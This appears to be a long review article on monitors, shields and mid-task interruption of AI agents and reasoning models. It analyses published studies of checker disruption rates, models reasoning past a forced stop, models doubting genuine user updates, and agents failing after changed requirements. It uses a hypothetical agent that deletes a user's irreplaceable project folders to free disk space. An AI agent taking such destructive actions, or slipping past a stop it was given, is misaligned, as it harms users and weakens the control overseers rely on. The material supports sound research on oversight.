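Drábik and colleagues counted the outcomes for all 341 sequences of up to four actions in a small model of the hospital rule. A monitor that never risked a violation let none through but cut short permitted sequences in 11% of cases. A monitor that risked a violation whenever a permitted ending was still possible cut short no permitted sequences but let violations through in 21% of cases. A compromise between the two did worse than the second monitor on both counts, letting violations through in 25% of cases and cutting short permitted sequences in 4%. It allowed a critical action but stopped the run unless the supervision came immediately, so it sometimes cut off the supervision that would have made the action acceptable.

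Edit automata, the monitors that Ligatti and colleagues introduced, can suppress a single action without stopping the program. Drábik and colleagues explain that such a monitor can also hold actions back until the whole sequence is known to obey the policy. This is difficult with an agent because it reads the result of one command before choosing the next, and a withheld command has no result. Zhong and colleagues' staging filesystem avoids this problem for files by letting the agent see its changes take effect before the user commits them.

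### Shields and minimal interference

Stopping a program just before it breaks the policy can be too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. Its solution is a shield, a program that computes in advance which situations still leave the agent a safe way forward.

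To build a shield, a developer needs the policy written in formal logic and a simplified model of the environment. The construction treats the task as a game in which the environment chooses what the agent observes and the agent chooses an action. The shield permits an action only if the agent can keep obeying the policy afterwards, whatever the environment does.

One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, 6 litres may flow in before it can close the valve again, and the tank may overflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

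A shield can offer the agent only safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. If the shield acts after the choice, the agent can submit a ranked list of actions and the shield takes the first safe one. A language-model agent could do the same. The disk-space agent might propose deleting the projects, clearing the cache and asking the user, in that order, and the harness would reject the deletion and clear the cache.

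Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are sound and interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation that the agent can't prevent.

This guarantee depends on the shield's model. At 94 litres, the inflow and outflow might both be 1 litre per second, in which case opening the valve would do no harm. The shield blocks it anyway because the model doesn't rule out a faster inflow. Similarly, a shield whose model leaves out backups would block the deletion of any project folder, even one with three copies elsewhere. It would still count as minimally interfering, though the user might think it interferes more than necessary.

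### Why preservation becomes a rate

All these definitions assume that every run either obeys the policy or doesn't. A policy such as "Don't delete work the user may need" is less clear-cut, because whether a deletion violates it can depend on facts that aren't on the computer, and two careful people may judge the same deletion differently. A checker that applies such a policy will let some violations through and stop some acceptable runs. A developer can measure how often it makes each mistake but can't prove that it makes none.

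Random token sampling causes a second difficulty. Transparency compares a run under the monitor with the same run without it, but the unmonitored run could itself have gone many ways. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 agent runs and found that repeated attempts at a task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then follow different strategies.

The outcomes also vary between runs. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of operations research problems, one agent attempted 107 tasks three times each with identical settings. It solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 every time, so it solved the other 33 in some attempts and failed them in others without any intervention. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that the same agent scored 0.80 in one run of an expense reimbursement task and 0.10 in another.

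Even a checker that changes nothing can therefore change the outcome if, like Thought-Aligner, it makes the agent generate its action again.

For language-model agents, transparency becomes a question of how often runs that would have succeeded still succeed with the checker in place. The share that fail instead is the disruption rate. Its counterpart, the recovery rate, is the share of runs that would have failed but succeed with the checker. A false alarm adds to the disruption rate only if it makes the run fail, so the disruption rate is the product of two shares:

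disruption rate = (share of successful runs interrupted) × (share of those that then fail).

A more accurate checker lowers the first factor. The second depends on how well the agent handles an interruption and on what information the correction contains.

### Does an accurate checker make intervention safe?

One argument is that intervention guided by an accurate checker should help, or at worst make no difference. The checker mostly interrupts runs that would otherwise fail, where interrupting does little harm, and it seldom interrupts runs that would succeed.

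Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this argument. The work is a preprint from Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses. It sorts tasks by their outcome with and without intervention:

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without | A | C (recovered) |
| Succeeds without | B (disrupted) | D |

If p is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, the recovery rate is r = C/(A + C) and the disruption rate is d = B/(B + D). The success rate then changes by

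p · r − (1 − p) · d.

This is positive when p is greater than d/(r + d). An agent that nearly always fails can therefore benefit even from an intervention that often spoils successful runs, because it has few successes to lose.

The checker in the experiment was a critic, a model that reads an agent's steps and estimates the probability that the run will fail. Vasudev and colleagues built it from a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and trained it on 7,636 steps from runs on HotPotQA and GAIA, labelling each run by whether it eventually succeeded. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94, which means it scores a random example from a failing run higher than a random example from a successful run 94% of the time.

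When the critic put the probability of failure above 0.6, the harness either rolled back the agent's latest action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and appended a warning that the critic predicted failure. Neither method gave the agent an explanation of what was wrong. Each run allowed up to 15 actions and 3 interventions. Vasudev and colleagues tried both methods with the critic's raw scores and with scores calibrated to correct for overconfidence.

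Each cell below gives the success rate without intervention, followed by the lowest and highest rates among the four variants, in percent.

| Agent's model | HotPotQA (100 tasks) | GAIA (30 tasks) | ALFWorld (202 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 49.7 to 54.7 | 18.9 → 8.9 to 14.5 | 5.8 → 6.9 to 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 66.7 to 70.3 | 34.4 → 23.3 to 31.1 | 14.7 → 13.4 to 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 34.7 to 38.5 | 46.7 → 12.2 to 16.7 | 16.1 → 15.3 to 16.6 |

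No variant beat the undisturbed agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost 25.5 to 29.3 points on HotPotQA and at least 30 on GAIA. On ALFWorld, where all three agents usually fail, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 2.8.

The losses for MiniMax are far too large to be due to chance, but the other results are less certain. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld, so they treat the 2.8-point gain as evidence only of the effect's direction. They report a p-value of 0.014 for this gain. If that is the value before their correction for testing four variants, it is slightly above the corrected threshold of 0.0125.

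### Why the critic did so badly

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee few false alarms. AUROC measures how well the critic ranks examples, whereas the number of false alarms depends on the threshold and on how many steps the critic checks. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs, Qwen solved 58 tasks unaided. With the critic, 78 tasks received at least three interventions. Even if these included all 42 tasks that Qwen had failed, the critic repeatedly interrupted at least 36 that Qwen had solved unaided, so it wasn't accurate in the sense the argument requires.

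With calibrated rollback on HotPotQA, Qwen solved 51.0% of tasks when the critic chose when to interrupt and 49.0% when the harness interrupted at random about as often. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that most of the harm comes from intervening at all. But the result also suggests that the critic was little better than chance at choosing when to intervene. This may be because its training labels marked even sensible steps as failing if they came from a failed run. A critic can score well on such labels by recognising difficult questions, without learning to recognise mistakes.

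The agent's reaction also matters, and the evidence for Vasudev and colleagues' view is better on this point. With raw scores, the critic interrupted GLM-4.7 about 2.5 times per task and MiniMax about 2.8 times. With rollback on HotPotQA, GLM's average success rate stayed at 70.3%, while MiniMax's fell from 64.0% to 38.0%. The share of HotPotQA runs in which MiniMax failed to give any answer rose from 3.3% without the critic to 46.1% with it, because repeated rollbacks used up its available steps.

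All the disruptions occurred on tasks that the undisturbed agent had solved in its first step or two. In one case, Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo", to a question about a Cantonese slang term. After three interventions it answered in Chinese characters, which the grader marked as wrong. Interruptions also helped in some runs. Qwen first named the wrong musician when asked who had released more solo albums, but after three interventions it researched the question and found the right one.

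Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in the first two steps, which they say recovers 2 to 3 points on tasks the agent usually solves. This advice doesn't suit every task. On ALFWorld, a rule that delayed intervention until later in the run removed Qwen's gains. Qwen solved 4.3% of tasks with rollback and 5.8% with the warning, compared with 5.8% without intervention.

**Changing the message.** On HotPotQA, removing the warning text raised Qwen's score from 49.7% to 52.0% and lowered GLM's from 71.0% to 68.7%. Both differences are too small to mean much. In another version, the agent's own model replaced the generic warning with an explanation of the problem. Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached undisturbed, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Unlike AgentTether's guidance, this explanation wasn't based on an analysis of an earlier failed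 run, so it was a guess at what was wrong, and a detailed wrong guess could easily be worse than a vague warning.

Vasudev and colleagues also calculated what rollback would achieve if the critic interrupted only the runs that were going to fail. The disruption rate would then be zero by definition. On HotPotQA, Qwen would gain 7.7 points, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax 4.0. A perfect predictor would therefore make intervention safe but not very effective, because most of the failing runs would fail again after rollback.

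Running the agent twice and always keeping the better result would gain 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points. This requires a perfect judge, but the critic picked the successful run in only 2 of the 8 cases where one of two Qwen runs had succeeded and the other had failed. A second run also helps little if the first has already deleted the project folders. Running the agent twice works for questions and for actions in a copy of the environment.

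### How much of the disruption is chance?

The two-run figures also show how often outcomes change without any intervention. Qwen solved 57.0% of the HotPotQA tasks in an average run, and at least one of two runs solved 68.0%. The second run therefore solved 11.0% of tasks that the first had failed. If the two runs are equally good on average, the second also failed 11.0% that the first had solved, which is a "disruption rate" of 19% of the first run's successes.

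The table shows this calculation for all three agents, with calibrated rollback for comparison. Vasudev and colleagues don't report these rates, but their HotPotQA results imply them.

| Agent's model | Recovered by rollback | Recovered by a plain rerun | Disrupted by rollback | Disrupted by a plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 18% | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 23% | 9% | 10% |
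| MiniMax-M2.1 | 11% | 31% | 46% | 17% |

For Qwen and GLM, rollback disrupted about as many successful runs as restarting would have, but it rescued fewer failed runs. Only MiniMax shows a large effect that chance can't explain.

This comparison is also uncertain because the preprint gives two figures for the gain from a perfect choice between two Qwen runs, 11.0 points in the main results and 5.3 in an appendix table. With the lower figure, chance would account for about half of Qwen's disruptions. But the wording experiment also suggests that chance plays a large part. The harness appends a warning without changing the action, so removing the text should leave the agent undisturbed. Yet Qwen scored 52.0% without the text, 5 points below its ordinary baseline.

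Some of the preprint's other figures are inconsistent. A table combining HotPotQA and GAIA lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax, which would leave its success rate almost unchanged. Elsewhere, the preprint reports 7.3 disruptions per recovery for MiniMax, which agrees with the HotPotQA rates above and with the collapse in its scores.

Other methods can also cause disruption. *Answer Engineering* (2026) edits a model's reasoning midway to keep it to a set procedure, such as analysing two hearing tests before naming a diagnosis. The paper reviews cases in which the model was right until the edit made it fail, and calls them "collateral degradations". It also cautions that its evaluation can't fully separate the benefit of repairing the procedure from a general steadying effect on the model's reasoning.

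A better experiment would measure the effect of chance directly. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes one for methods that alter a model's internal activity. Researchers would first identify unedited runs that go wrong and then recover unaided. They would apply the same edit to those runs and to matched runs that stay wrong, then compare the answers and any new errors. With agents, this would mean running each task several times without the checker and several times with it. If an agent solved a task in nine out of ten runs without the checker but only three out of ten with it, that would be much clearer evidence of disruption than a single pair of runs.

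### Can a small pilot predict the result?

The formula for the change in success has to give the right answer if r, d and p all come from the same runs, because it only restates the results of those runs. It becomes useful if a developer can estimate the rates from a small trial and use them to decide whether to switch the checker on. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks for this.

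They tried it with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks and found p ≈ 0.89, r ≈ 0.12 and d ≈ 0.56. The expected change is

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045,

a gain of about 4.5 points. The threshold is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. Since the agent fails 89% of the time, the pilot recommends intervention, even though more than half of the agent's successes would be lost.

In the full evaluation, the effect was in the direction the pilot predicted, but smaller. Without intervention, Qwen failed 94% of the 202 tasks. At that failure rate, the pilot's r and d predict a gain of about 8 points, but calibrated rollback, the method Vasudev and colleagues recommend for pilots, gained 1.1 points.

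When the agent rarely succeeds, the pilot contains too few successes to estimate d well. The reported figures are consistent with three runs of each task, with 16 successes out of 150. The intervention disrupted 9 of those successes and recovered 16 of the 134 failures, for a net gain of 7 runs, or 4.7 points, which matches the gain the pilot measured. The 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 16 is about 33% to 77%, and even that is too narrow if repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. If the agent nearly always succeeds, the pilot contains too few failures to estimate r.

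Rates from one kind of task also can't be used for another. On HotPotQA, Qwen fails 43% of the time, so the ALFWorld rates predict a change of

0.43 × 0.12 − 0.57 × 0.56 ≈ −0.27,

a loss of about 27 points. The measured loss was between 2 and 7. Vasudev and colleagues themselves warn that pilot estimates probably won't transfer between kinds of task. This is hard to square with their claim that r and d depend mainly on the agent, since the same agent had a disruption rate of 56% in one setting and about 18% in the other. One possible reason is that an agent that solves only a tenth of its tasks often succeeds by luck, and would lose many of those successes in a rerun as well.

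### Weighing harm against lost work

The critic in these experiments predicts whether the agent will fail at its task, not whether it will violate a policy. If a grader counts gigabytes freed, deleting the project folders is a success, so an accurate critic would not interrupt. A safety checker that prevented the deletion would count as a disruption in the table of outcomes, because a run that had scored as a success would now free less space. The calculation for a safety checker therefore has to include harm as well as task success.

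Drábik and colleagues gave each sequence of actions a probability and an impact, and compared the damage from violations that a monitor lets through with the loss from permitted sequences that it cuts short. In the hospital example, they measured impact by the number of unsafe actions. The monitor that allowed every risky action that could still end well let through an average damage of 0.28. One that allowed a single unsupervised critical action, but not a second immediately afterwards, reduced the damage to 0.23 and caused a small loss of 0.02.

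The same idea gives a break-even point for correcting an agent. The formula below is an extension of the trade-off between recovery and disruption, not a published result, and its numbers are invented. Let v be the share of runs that would violate the policy without a checker, a the share of those violations that correction averts, and d the share of the other runs that it disrupts. Let H be the harm from one violation, measured in completed tasks. To keep things simple, suppose that every run that doesn't violate the policy would complete its task, and that checking costs nothing. Correction then pays if

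v · a · H > (1 − v) · d,

or H > (1 − v) · d / (v · a).

Suppose 2% of runs would violate the policy, and correction prevents 90% of those violations but ruins 10% of the good runs. Out of 1,000 runs, it prevents 18 violations and ruins 98 good runs. Correction is worthwhile if one violation does more harm than losing 98/18, or about 5.4, completed tasks.

The decision is easy for the disk-space agent, but it would be different for an agent whose typical violation is a badly formatted report. The break-even also depends heavily on how common violations are. If only 1 run in 1,000 violates the policy, it rises to 111 completed tasks. Reducing disruption from 10% to 1% brings it back down to about 11.

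Measured losses can replace the invented disruption rate. MiniMax completed 25.5 fewer tasks per 100 on HotPotQA with calibrated rollback. If a safety checker caused a loss that large and prevented the same 18 violations per 1,000 runs, it would still be worth using if one violation was worse than losing about 14 completed tasks. A developer who looked only at the success rate would switch the checker off, which would probably be a mistake for an agent that can delete irreplaceable files.

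The formula overstates the benefit of correction if an interruption can itself cause harm, such as by stopping the agent halfway through moving a folder. If 1% of the good runs became violations this way, the checker would prevent a net 8.2 violations per 1,000 runs instead of 18, and the break-even would rise from 5.4 to about 12 completed tasks.

Counting a disrupted run as a lost task is too harsh if the disruption loses only part of the task's value. When the disk-space checker is wrong about a folder, the user has to answer an unnecessary question from the agent. If that takes away a tenth of the finished job's value, the checker is worthwhile as long as the harm from a violation is at least about half the value of a completed task.

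## How reasoning models respond when interrupted

The harm an interruption does depends partly on how the model continues afterward. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, by Wu, Miroyan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, measures this on mathematics and programming problems. The models have no tools and nothing to delete, so the experiments test only how well they reason after someone interrupts their reasoning.

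### Cutting a trace partway

Each test starts with an uninterrupted run, which shows how long the model's full trace is. The researchers cut this trace at a fraction X of its length (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%), add the interruption and have the model continue. If q is the question, r the reasoning before the cut and i the interruption, the model M produces

M(q, r, i) → (r′, a′),

where r′ is any further reasoning and a′ is the final answer. The two measures are

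accuracy: A(X) = P(a′ is correct | X, i)

length: L(X) = tokens in r′ + tokens in a′.

If the interruption changes the problem, the answer has to be correct for the changed version.

The mathematics problems come from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (harder, competition-style problems) and AIME (a difficult American contest). The programming problems come from LiveCodeBench. The main experiments use Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, three fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AIME has few problems, so each model attempted it 16 times, compared with once for the other sets.

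Wu and colleagues interrupt models by forcing them to stop reasoning, asking them to hurry, or telling them that the problem has changed. They call the typical failures reasoning leakage, panic and self-doubt. These terms describe patterns in the text and don't imply that the models feel anything.

### Forcing the model to stop

The researchers force a stop by inserting the marker that normally ends a reasoning trace. In a stricter version, they also begin the answer, for example by opening a block of code. Accuracy is mostly higher when the cut comes later, so a trace cut in half is usually still useful. Magistral is an exception on AIME and programming, where some cuts slightly improved its results.

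But the marker doesn't always end the reasoning. After an early stop on a hard problem, the model may keep reasoning inside the final answer, which is called reasoning leakage and can make the answer up to ten times as long as it would have been after a full trace. In one programming task, the model had to decide whether removing a road would lengthen the shortest route between two points. It began an ordinary program, then filled the comments with a long argument about the right condition, including "I'm stuck" and "Let me think again".

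Leaked reasoning can be useful. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, was solving a puzzle in which Chris is 4, Ben is "two times older" and Caroline is "three times older" than Ben. When forced to answer, it gave 12, but then it explained its answer step by step and arrived at 24, the intended answer. The user gets a better answer, but not as quickly as the stop was meant to produce one.

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found the same behaviour when software ended a trace early because the model seemed to have settled on an answer. Some models kept reasoning after the inserted end marker and later wrote a second one themselves. Depending on the stopping method, QwQ-32B did this in 23% or 34% of runs on average, and Qwen3-14B in only 1% to 3%. It never happened in the runs they examined where the model had ended its own trace. For one model on MATH-500, it was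 rare when the cut removed less than a fifth of the reasoning but happened about 40% of the time when more than nine-tenths was removed.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models gave too little attention to the inserted marker. Attention is the weight a model puts on each earlier token when it writes the next one, so they tested this by raising the marker's weight. A 14-billion-parameter model had originally resumed reasoning in 99 of 500 MATH-500 runs. With the extra weight, it did so in only 19% of those 99, and its answers in them shrank from 1,678 tokens to 777. Accuracy in those runs also fell, from 91.9% to 79.8%, which suggests that some of the leaked reasoning had helped the model answer correctly. Accuracy rose slightly in the other 401 runs, so the total number of correct answers hardly changed.

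Stopping a model early reduces its accuracy much less when the software waits for a usable answer. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), a controller cancels the rest of the reasoning trace once it accepts an intermediate answer. This cut the average time on 768 questions by 34%, while correct answers fell from 654 to 652. The controller accepted 25 wrong answers, but the model would have corrected only 2 of them by continuing. A safety checker has less choice about when to interrupt, because it has to stop the agent before the harmful action, whether or not the reasoning has reached a convenient point.

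### Asking the model to hurry

A model asked to hurry can keep reasoning. The researchers insert a few sentences in the model's own voice, saying that the user wants an answer soon and ending with a promise to "deliver the solution without delay". Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally write less afterward, while Magistral changes little. At the 90% point, the request can lengthen the output because the model uses more tokens discussing the request than it had left to write.

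On easy problems the models stay about as accurate as before. On AIME and LiveCodeBench they sometimes abandon the reasoning almost at once, and accuracy falls by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues call this panic, and count a run as panic if the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context. This rule agreed with the researchers' own labels on 90% of 50 runs.

In one AIME problem, Jen picks 4 numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery then draws 4. She wins a prize if at least 2 match and the grand prize if all 4 do. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize. Of the 210 possible draws, 115 win a prize and one of those wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1/115. The required answer is the numerator plus the denominator, which is 116.

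GPT-OSS had already found the 115 when the request arrived. It closed its reasoning immediately and derived the 115 again in its answer, but then divided 1/210 by 115/210 and wrote 1/105 instead of 1/115. Its final answer was 106. A brief check would probably have caught the error.

GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 27% of AIME runs when the request came at the 10% point, 31% at the 30% point and 5% at the 90% point. On LiveCodeBench, its rate never exceeded 8.3%. Larger models don't necessarily panic less, since GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of runs, compared with 30.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. Shorter reasoning steps may make panic more common. Prompting Qwen3-8B to keep each step short raised its panic rate on AIME from 3.8% to 13.1%.

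Wu and colleagues report that panic accounts for over 90% of the new errors models make when hurried, and up to 80% of the overall fall in accuracy. The figures can differ because a hurried model also gets some answers right that it would otherwise have got wrong. Suppose hurrying spoils 20 answers, 18 of them through panic, and 10 other panicked runs turn a wrong answer into a right one. Panic then causes 90% of the new errors, but 80% of the overall loss, which is 8 of 10 answers.

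The 80% is also a maximum, so panic explains less of the loss in other cases. Neither figure measures how likely a hurried model is to panic.

### Telling the model that the problem has changed

For the third kind of interruption, the researchers needed updates that a model can't safely ignore. They had GPT-5 alter each problem and write a message that restores the original, then checked every pair by hand. In one altered problem, the model has to find the smallest possible perimeter of a triangle with two sides of length 10 and a third side of prime length. The answer is 22. The update changes the equal sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third side, and changes the goal to finding the largest perimeter, which makes the answer 31.

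A model might have memorised the original problem and answered 31 without using the update. To rule this out, the researchers gave models the altered problems with no update and marked their responses against the original answers. The models scored close to zero.

Updates reduced accuracy, and late ones usually did the most harm, with drops of up to 60%. When the update came 30% of the way through the model's reasoning, self-doubt caused roughly 80% of the errors. In these runs, the model questioned whether the update was genuine or correct and continued with the old problem, even though its instructions had warned it to expect updates from the user. For example, one programming task first let judges award scores from 0 to y, and the update changed the range to 1 to y. The model wrote "Wait, no" and went back and forth between the update and the original statement.

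"Self-doubt" is a slightly misleading name, since the model often relies too much on its earlier reasoning and doubts the user. It was more common in mathematics than in programming. GPT-OSS showed very little of it but was the model most prone to panic. A model that handles one kind of interruption well may therefore handle another badly, so developers have to test each kind separately. GPT-5 classified the failures for the self-doubt figures, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of 50 examples.

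*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) alters models' reasoning traces at fixed points, sometimes by inserting errors, and measures whether the models still reach the right answer. It recommends that training preserve "appropriate doubt". A model that questions inserted text is behaving well when that text is wrong. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, accepting the update is always right because every update is genuine and useful.

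### Accepting the update in the model's own voice

Wu and colleagues address this by adding a short text after the update, written as if the model had produced it. It begins "I have verified that the update is provided by the user", followed by a statement that the reasoning now has to change. The model has not verified anything, but the text still steers what the model writes next.

This removed self-doubt entirely on GSM8K and MATH-500 and made the models considerably more accurate there. A paraphrase worked about as well, so the exact wording doesn't seem to matter much. A clear gap remained on AIME, and Qwen3 still handled updates badly in programming. After accepting an update on a hard problem, the model still has to work out which of its earlier results hold. Qwen3-1.7B did far worse than its uninterrupted baseline even on GSM8K.

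The models did slightly worse when the update came as a new user message than when it was inserted into the trace with the own-voice text, but better than when it was inserted without that text. The difference was largest for Magistral on the two easier sets. Qwen3 supports only one block of reasoning per reply, and both Qwen3 and Magistral often broke the expected format after a new message. The researchers accepted correct answers in any format, but this may not have removed the problem. The comparison therefore can't establish whether the voice matters or whether these models had too little training with messages that arrive mid-reasoning.

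Continuing usually took less reasoning than restarting. If an update comes at the 90% point and the corrected problem needs a trace of the same length, starting over brings the total to 190% of the original reasoning, because a full new trace is added to the 90% already done. For GPT-OSS on programming problems, the total with an update never exceeded 110% of the original, and accuracy stayed about the same wherever the update came, so continuing is clearly better. For Qwen3 on programming problems, the saving is less attractive because continuing may produce a wrong answer and make a restart necessary anyway.

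### Changing the goal of a whole task

An agent that has already acted when it is interrupted must correct the effects of its actions as well as its reasoning. *When Users Change Their Mind*, by Zou, Miao and colleagues, includes an example in which an agent compares walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh. After the agent has requested a route, the user adds that the trip starts at Randyland, a local attraction. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reports times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it edits the field and recalculates the route.

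InterruptBench is a benchmark of 165 tasks on websites modelled on real ones, such as a shop, a forum and a map. The user interrupts to supply a missing detail (**addition**), correct a mistake (**revision**) or drop a requirement (**retraction**). The harness replays the agent's run on the initial request up to a set point, 60% of the way through by default, and then delivers the user's message.

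To measure how quickly agents adapt, Zou and colleagues calculate the share of tasks completed within k actions of the interruption:

SR(k) = (1/N) · Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ k].

N is the number of tasks, τᵢ is the number of actions the agent needed to complete task i after the interruption, and the bracket equals 1 if τᵢ is at most k and 0 otherwise. The curves rise quickly for about ten actions and then flatten, so an agent that hasn't adapted by then seldom does so later. After an addition, for example, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty.

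The table gives success rates calculated from the benchmark's outcome counts. The first number in each cell is for runs that never received the update, and the second is for runs that did. The last column shows how many tasks succeeded without the retraction message but failed with it.

| Agent's model | Addition (%) | Revision (%) | Retraction (%) | Lost after retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 | 6 of 50 |
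| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 | 8 of 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 | 5 of 29 |
| Qwen3 | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 | 9 of 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 | 7 of 27 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 | 10 of 21 |

The large gains don't show that interruptions help agents, because the uninterrupted agent pursues the old request but is graded against the new one, so it should nearly always fail. A fairer baseline would give an agent the full request at the start.

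The last column is more informative about disruption because it covers tasks that the agents could complete without the update. Every update was supposed to be essential, yet Opus completed 50 tasks without being told that a requirement had been dropped, either because the requirement made no difference or because the agent ignored it. When told, Opus failed 12% of such tasks and Mistral failed 48%. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, since results also vary when an agent simply repeats a task, and the numbers are small.

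Interrupted agents didn't generally take many more actions, but some wrote much more. After an addition, every model's average number of actions changed by less than one, but Haiku wrote about 1,700 extra tokens per task, compared with 38 for Qwen3. Haiku's increase was largest, at about 2,600 tokens, on tasks it failed both with and without the update. After a retraction, every model took fewer actions, with average drops of 1.7 to 8.1. This may only be because the task had become easier, since the baseline agent was still trying to meet the extra requirement.

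Zou and colleagues report that late interruptions help the strongest model but harm weaker ones. Opus's score rose from 47% when interrupted at the 20% point to 57% at the 80% point, while Sonnet's fell from 47% to 42%. The evidence for the smaller models is unreliable because the published results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical at three of the four interruption points.

Two other benchmarks are better designed to separate the effect of the interruption from the difficulty of the task. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) compares agents that receive every requirement at the start with agents that receive the same requirements in stages, with or without corrections from the user. *EchoChain* (2026) tests voice models that can listen while they speak and includes a control in which the speakers take turns. No model passed more than half of the 200 interrupted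 conversations, and comparison with the control indicated that the interruption itself caused a substantial share of the failures. Some models continued with the old answer, some stopped taking the interruption into account, and others responded to it but no longer pursued the original goal.

### Several interruptions in one task

InterruptBench tests how agents handle repeated corrections by giving them up to three updates of mixed kinds, each of which supplies something the agent needs. Five of the six agents improved with every update. Opus, for example, completed 5% of tasks with no updates, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. The exception was DeepSeek, which fell from 21.2% with two updates to 20.6% with three. Zou and colleagues interpret this as later updates interfering with earlier ones, but a difference of one task out of 165 is too small to support that interpretation.

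Rising scores were almost guaranteed, because an agent with only one of three necessary updates is bound to do badly. Comparing the three-update runs with the single-update tests in the table above is more informative, because the agents in both end up with all the information. Sonnet and Haiku did about as well after three updates as after one. Compared with their averages over the three single-update scenarios, Opus did about 12 points worse, DeepSeek 8, Mistral 6 and Qwen3 3.

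The requests that needed three updates also started further from the user's real goal, so the loss may come from having more to repair. These results show no sign of a general collapse under repeated correction, at least up to three messages. MiniMax-M2.1 did collapse under repeated warnings, but those warnings contained no useful information. An agent can apparently cope with several interruptions if each contains information it can use, although some agents perform worse.

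### Newer agents in a changing workspace

The agents in InterruptBench use models from 2025. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 coding agents, including several current ones. It saves an agent's state partway through a task and continues from it twice, once with nothing changed and once with a change that matters to the task. The change may be a colleague's edit, a new requirement, corrective feedback or a tool that now works differently. The benchmark has 120 scenarios, each with nine possible moments for the change.

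The "Successes kept" column gives the share of the agent's successes in the unchanged version that it repeated in the changed one. The last column gives the percentage-point difference between late and early changes on a score that mainly requires success in both versions.

| Agent's model | Unchanged (%) | Changed (%) | Successes kept (%) | Late minus early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 24.8 | 30.2 | −20.1 |
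| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0 | 18.3 | 26.0 | −15.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 16.1 | 26.5 | −11.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 | 12.6 | 23.9 | −12.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 34.6 | +2.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 19.5 | 6.8 | 25.2 | +3.0 |

Stronger agents complete more tasks in both versions, but they don't keep a consistently larger share of their successes. Late changes hurt the four strongest agents most, the opposite of the pattern Zou and colleagues describe. Weak agents have few paired successes to lose, so their small gains mean little.

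The drop partly reflects extra checks in the changed version, not just a failure to cope with interruption. For example, the agent may have to preserve a colleague's work or gather fresh evidence before it declares the task finished. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used a function that a colleague had just added, then deleted it while fixing the original problem. All 39 original tests passed, but the run failed because the colleague's function was gone. No agent succeeded in both versions of any scenario where a tool or session changed or the agent's evidence had become out of date.

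That last failure matters for correcting an agent mid-task. A checker may stop the disk-space agent's deletion and tell it to look for a backup, but the agent also has to recognise that its earlier list of folders may be out of date.

### What outsiders can interrupt

Most providers of closed models don't let customers read or edit a model's original trace while it is being written, so outside researchers can't repeat Wu and colleagues' experiments on those models. As a substitute, Wu's team switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its thoughts as part of an ordinary answer, which they could cut short. All three failures appeared, but the model performed far below its normal level, so this is weak evidence about how it behaves when its own reasoning is interrupted.

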